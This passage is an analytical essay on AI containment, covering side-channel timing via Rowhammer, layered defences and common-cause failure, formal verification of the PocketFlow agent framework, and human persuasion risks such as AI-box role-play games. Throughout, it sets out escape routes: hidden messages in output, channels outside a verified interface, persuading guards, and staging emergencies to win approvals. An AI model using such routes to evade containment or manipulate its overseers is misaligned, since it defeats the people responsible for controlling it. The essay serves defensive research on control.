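Arithmetic can also reveal something about the machine. The rounding error in a long sum depends on how the computer divided up the work, so a program could infer, for example, that eight cores had each added an eighth of the numbers. This leak is probably minor, since it exposes the computer's design but nothing about its users.

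A more serious objection is that determinism assumes the hardware computes correctly. Random memory errors are rare and carry no useful information, but Rowhammer lets a program cause errors, and whether a bit flips depends on how fast the program reads memory. A program with no clock might therefore time an instruction by placing it between reads and checking for flipped bits. Even a crude clock could make attacks like Spectre possible again. This idea is speculative and may not work in practice.

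The supporters' mathematics is right, but real hardware can depart from it, as the objectors say. An operator can test for such departures by running the same program on two computers of different makes and comparing the results. A difference would mean that something besides the stated inputs had affected the calculation. The test at least doubles the amount of computation and does not stop outgoing leaks.

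Determinism also helps only if the AI can do its task without information from outside. A program can learn to play Go by playing against itself, but an agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers.

### Layers that fail together

Because each of these defences relies on an assumption that may be false, Babcock and colleagues recommend combining several in layers. The attacker has to break through the inner layers before it can examine the outer ones, and alarms in the outer layers give staff time to respond.

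Suppose an AI has to get through three layers, each of which fails against 5 percent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, all three fail against 0.05³ = 0.0125 percent of attacks, or one in 8,000. But suppose 2 percent of attacks exploit something all three layers rely on. Each layer still fails against only 5 percent of attacks, but all three now fail together against about 2 percent, which is 160 times as many.

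Engineers call it common-cause failure when one fault defeats several protective layers at once. Adding a fourth layer would reduce the first figure to 0.000625 percent, but the second would stay at about 2 percent if the new layer relied on the same thing as the others.

Testing is unlikely to reveal a rare common cause of failure, but one that affected just one attack in 8,000 would double the first figure. To be 95 percent confident that all the layers fail together in fewer than one attack in 8,000, an operator would have to run about 24,000 tests without seeing it happen. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the tests.

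The operator can reduce the risk by choosing layers that depend on different things. A container inside another container adds little protection if both rely on the same kernel. A virtual machine and a restricted programming language have less in common, but Rowhammer could defeat both because each relies on memory keeping its contents. A firewall on a separate computer would not depend on that memory. Running several dissimilar systems takes more work because someone has to maintain and patch each one.

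AI systems that check each other's work can also fail for the same reason. Companies often require two people to approve a dangerous action, which helps because the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and that the same malicious text may deceive all of them. They recommend human review, hardware-enforced limits, or mathematical proof instead.

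### A proof about the boundary

An AI agent usually acts through a framework, an ordinary program that receives the model's output and carries out the requested action. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that a framework obeys a policy whatever the model requests. They applied their method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, as follows:

1. They defined the actions that the framework accepts, which fall into four kinds.
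2. They wrote a model of the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In this model, the AI is a procedure with no content, so the checker has to allow for any of the permitted kinds of action at every step, in any order.
3. They stated a policy. The agent may read only files in its own workspace, use only the tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps.
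4. They described a simpler, abstract system and proved that it always obeys the policy. Then they proved that the framework starts in a state that matches the abstract system, and that each step it takes matches a step there. It follows that no sequence of actions, however long, can break the policy.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in less than three seconds. The theorem applies equally to a superintelligence and a random number generator, because it covers every action either could choose.

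This is useful only if the operator keeps the interface narrow. If one of the permitted tools is a general command line, the proof shows only that the agent used a permitted tool. PocketFlow is also deliberately minimal, and nobody yet knows how well the method will work for frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

Moon and Varshney are open about what the proof leaves out. It assumes that every effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface. It therefore does not cover these cases:

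- direct calls to Python or to libraries in other languages
- file or network access by some other route
- unexpected interactions between things that happen at the same time
- bugs in the software that runs the framework
- flaws in the operating system's kernel
- hardware faults, timing and side channels
- the content of the AI's output, such as whether it is true or manipulative.

The policy must also be correct, and the operator must trust Dafny and the code that turns the model's text into an action. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit damage from whatever the proof does not cover. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also treats the model as an adversary that knows all the rules, and it too excludes side channels and physical tampering.

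A second test showed that a correct proof can be empty. The agent searched documents, and the standard policy template had no field for its most sensitive action. When the language model writing the specification could see the framework's code, it left the nearest equivalent field blank. The policy required every entry in that field to be allowed, which was true because there were no entries. The proof passed all three quality checks while nothing monitored the action. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check for empty fields, which should catch this particular fault.

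They also argue that a more capable AI does not weaken the guarantee, because the remaining assumptions concern ordinary code. This is only partly convincing. The AI's ability does not affect whether the real system matches the model, but a more capable AI is more likely to find any mismatch.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more ambitious research programme, guaranteed safe AI, which seeks proofs about how an AI's actions will affect the world. It requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a proof that these outcomes will not occur or are sufficiently unlikely. Supporters say the model can include uncertainty and need not describe everything for a narrow task such as running a power grid.

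Critics doubt that anyone can list every kind of harm, or model people or living things well enough for such a proof to mean much. The Sancus case supports them, since even one small processor turned out to differ from its formal model. Moon and Varshney avoid much of this difficulty by proving only which actions the framework takes, so their proof does not show whether those actions are harmless.

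### The operator reads the output

An AI is useful only if its output reaches people, so the operator has to leave a channel open for that output. She can try to make the channel safer by restricting what the AI may say.

In a role-playing experiment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and persuaded people playing the guards to release him, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Others repeated the experiment with similar results. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that the guards sometimes won. Games between a few volunteers are weak evidence of how trained staff would respond to a real system, but they show that a person can sometimes persuade guards to release them.

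Babcock and colleagues conclude that people should not have two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. At a still higher level, they would treat even its logs with great care. An operator could restrict the AI to multiple-choice answers, although Babcock and colleagues say this would make it much less useful and harder to study. Each answer to a question with four options carries 2 bits, so the AI would need 128 answers to reveal a 256-bit key.

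But the number of bits does not limit how much harm an answer can do. If a doctor asks whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" is only one bit but could kill people. The operator needs a way to check important answers without relying on the same AI.

Output can also bypass the protective layers. An image might contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the program that displays it. If the AI writes a program and someone runs it on an ordinary computer, the container no longer restricts what the program does.

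Requiring several people to agree makes it harder for an AI to persuade them to relax its restrictions. In Guillotine, at least five of the seven administrators have to approve any relaxation, but three are enough to tighten the restrictions. If the AI had a 20 percent chance of persuading each administrator, and these chances were independent, it would persuade at least five of them only about 0.5 percent of the time. The chances would not be independent if the AI staged an emergency that convinced everyone at once.

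Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a kind of side channel in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for RAND, a US research organisation. They consider persuasion an uncertain method of attack, since each attempt may alert somebody. This is a good reason to involve several people and make it easy for them to report strange requests. The chance of detection is less reassuring if the AI's normal work includes advising those people, because they may not recognise an attempt at persuasion.

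### From today's agents to a superintelligence

The agents in the 2026 incidents used known classes of attack, often made many attempts, and left signs that staff could have acted on. Defences against such agents do not have to be perfect. Tested network blocks, short lists of permitted actions and prompt responses to alarms would probably stop many escapes and give staff time to notice others.

A system far beyond human ability would make all of these less reliable. It might find flaws on its first attempt, hide the signs, or persuade the person who receives the alarm. Redwood Research doubts that even a large cloud provider's good security would survive hundreds of thousands of years of human-level effort to break it, which a large group of AI systems could complete quickly.

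Yampolskiy concludes that containment measures such as restricted environments, off switches and tripwires are temporary at best, and says that this is generally agreed. He adds that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence even in principle, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. He helped write the 2016 requirements, which is consistent with this view because those containers were meant for testing systems during development.

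The missing proof is a reason for caution, but it does not show that containment must fail. The halting argument does not show this either, since it rules out only a perfect judge of every program. Yampolskiy's claim about partial safety also seems too strong. If a container reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent, the remaining risk would still be frightening, but the container would be well worth having.

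Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful, but present their view as a hypothesis to test. They accept that perfect containment may be impossible. But a superintelligence would still face limits on computation, information and physical action, and they think engineers could base safeguards on these limits. These safeguards would aim to make attacks take more time and resources and be easier to detect.

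One of their examples is a one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so an eavesdropper without the key can learn only the message's length from it, however intelligent they are. However, the proof covers only the encrypted text. People still have to generate, deliver and store the key, and an attacker could try to obtain it at any of these stages.

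*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the RAND report for relying on safeguards that human attackers have already defeated, such as air gaps, which the Stuxnet worm crossed. It also argues that the report's repeated security reviews could take years, which may be too slow if AI improves quickly. It supports the proposal to have several people guard each secret. The commentary's examples show that these safeguards can fail, but not that stronger versions would be useless.

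The RAND report is mainly about protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence, whereas Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep an AI inside its test environment. In another RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop an AI reliably once it has spread around the world. If he is right, defenders may have no good fallback if a container fails even once.

*Option control* asks whether people could leave a superintelligence with no option that has more than a trivial chance of leading to a takeover. If they could, its motives would not matter for that risk. Many discussions assume this is impossible, and the strongest version of the argument is that only another superintelligent agent could stop the first. People would then have to trust the second agent, which might share the first one's faults or cooperate with it.

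A defence is more likely to hold against a superintelligence if it does not rely on the attacker's limitations. Alarms, quick repairs and resistance to persuasion all rely on the attacker being slow, clumsy or unconvincing. A missing physical connection, a limit on outgoing data and a proof that covers every action do not rely on such weaknesses in the same way, but they work only if the real machine matches its description. These defences are strongest when the AI can do and say very little. Giving a superintelligence more freedom can make it more useful, but the operator then has to rely more on noticing when something goes wrong.
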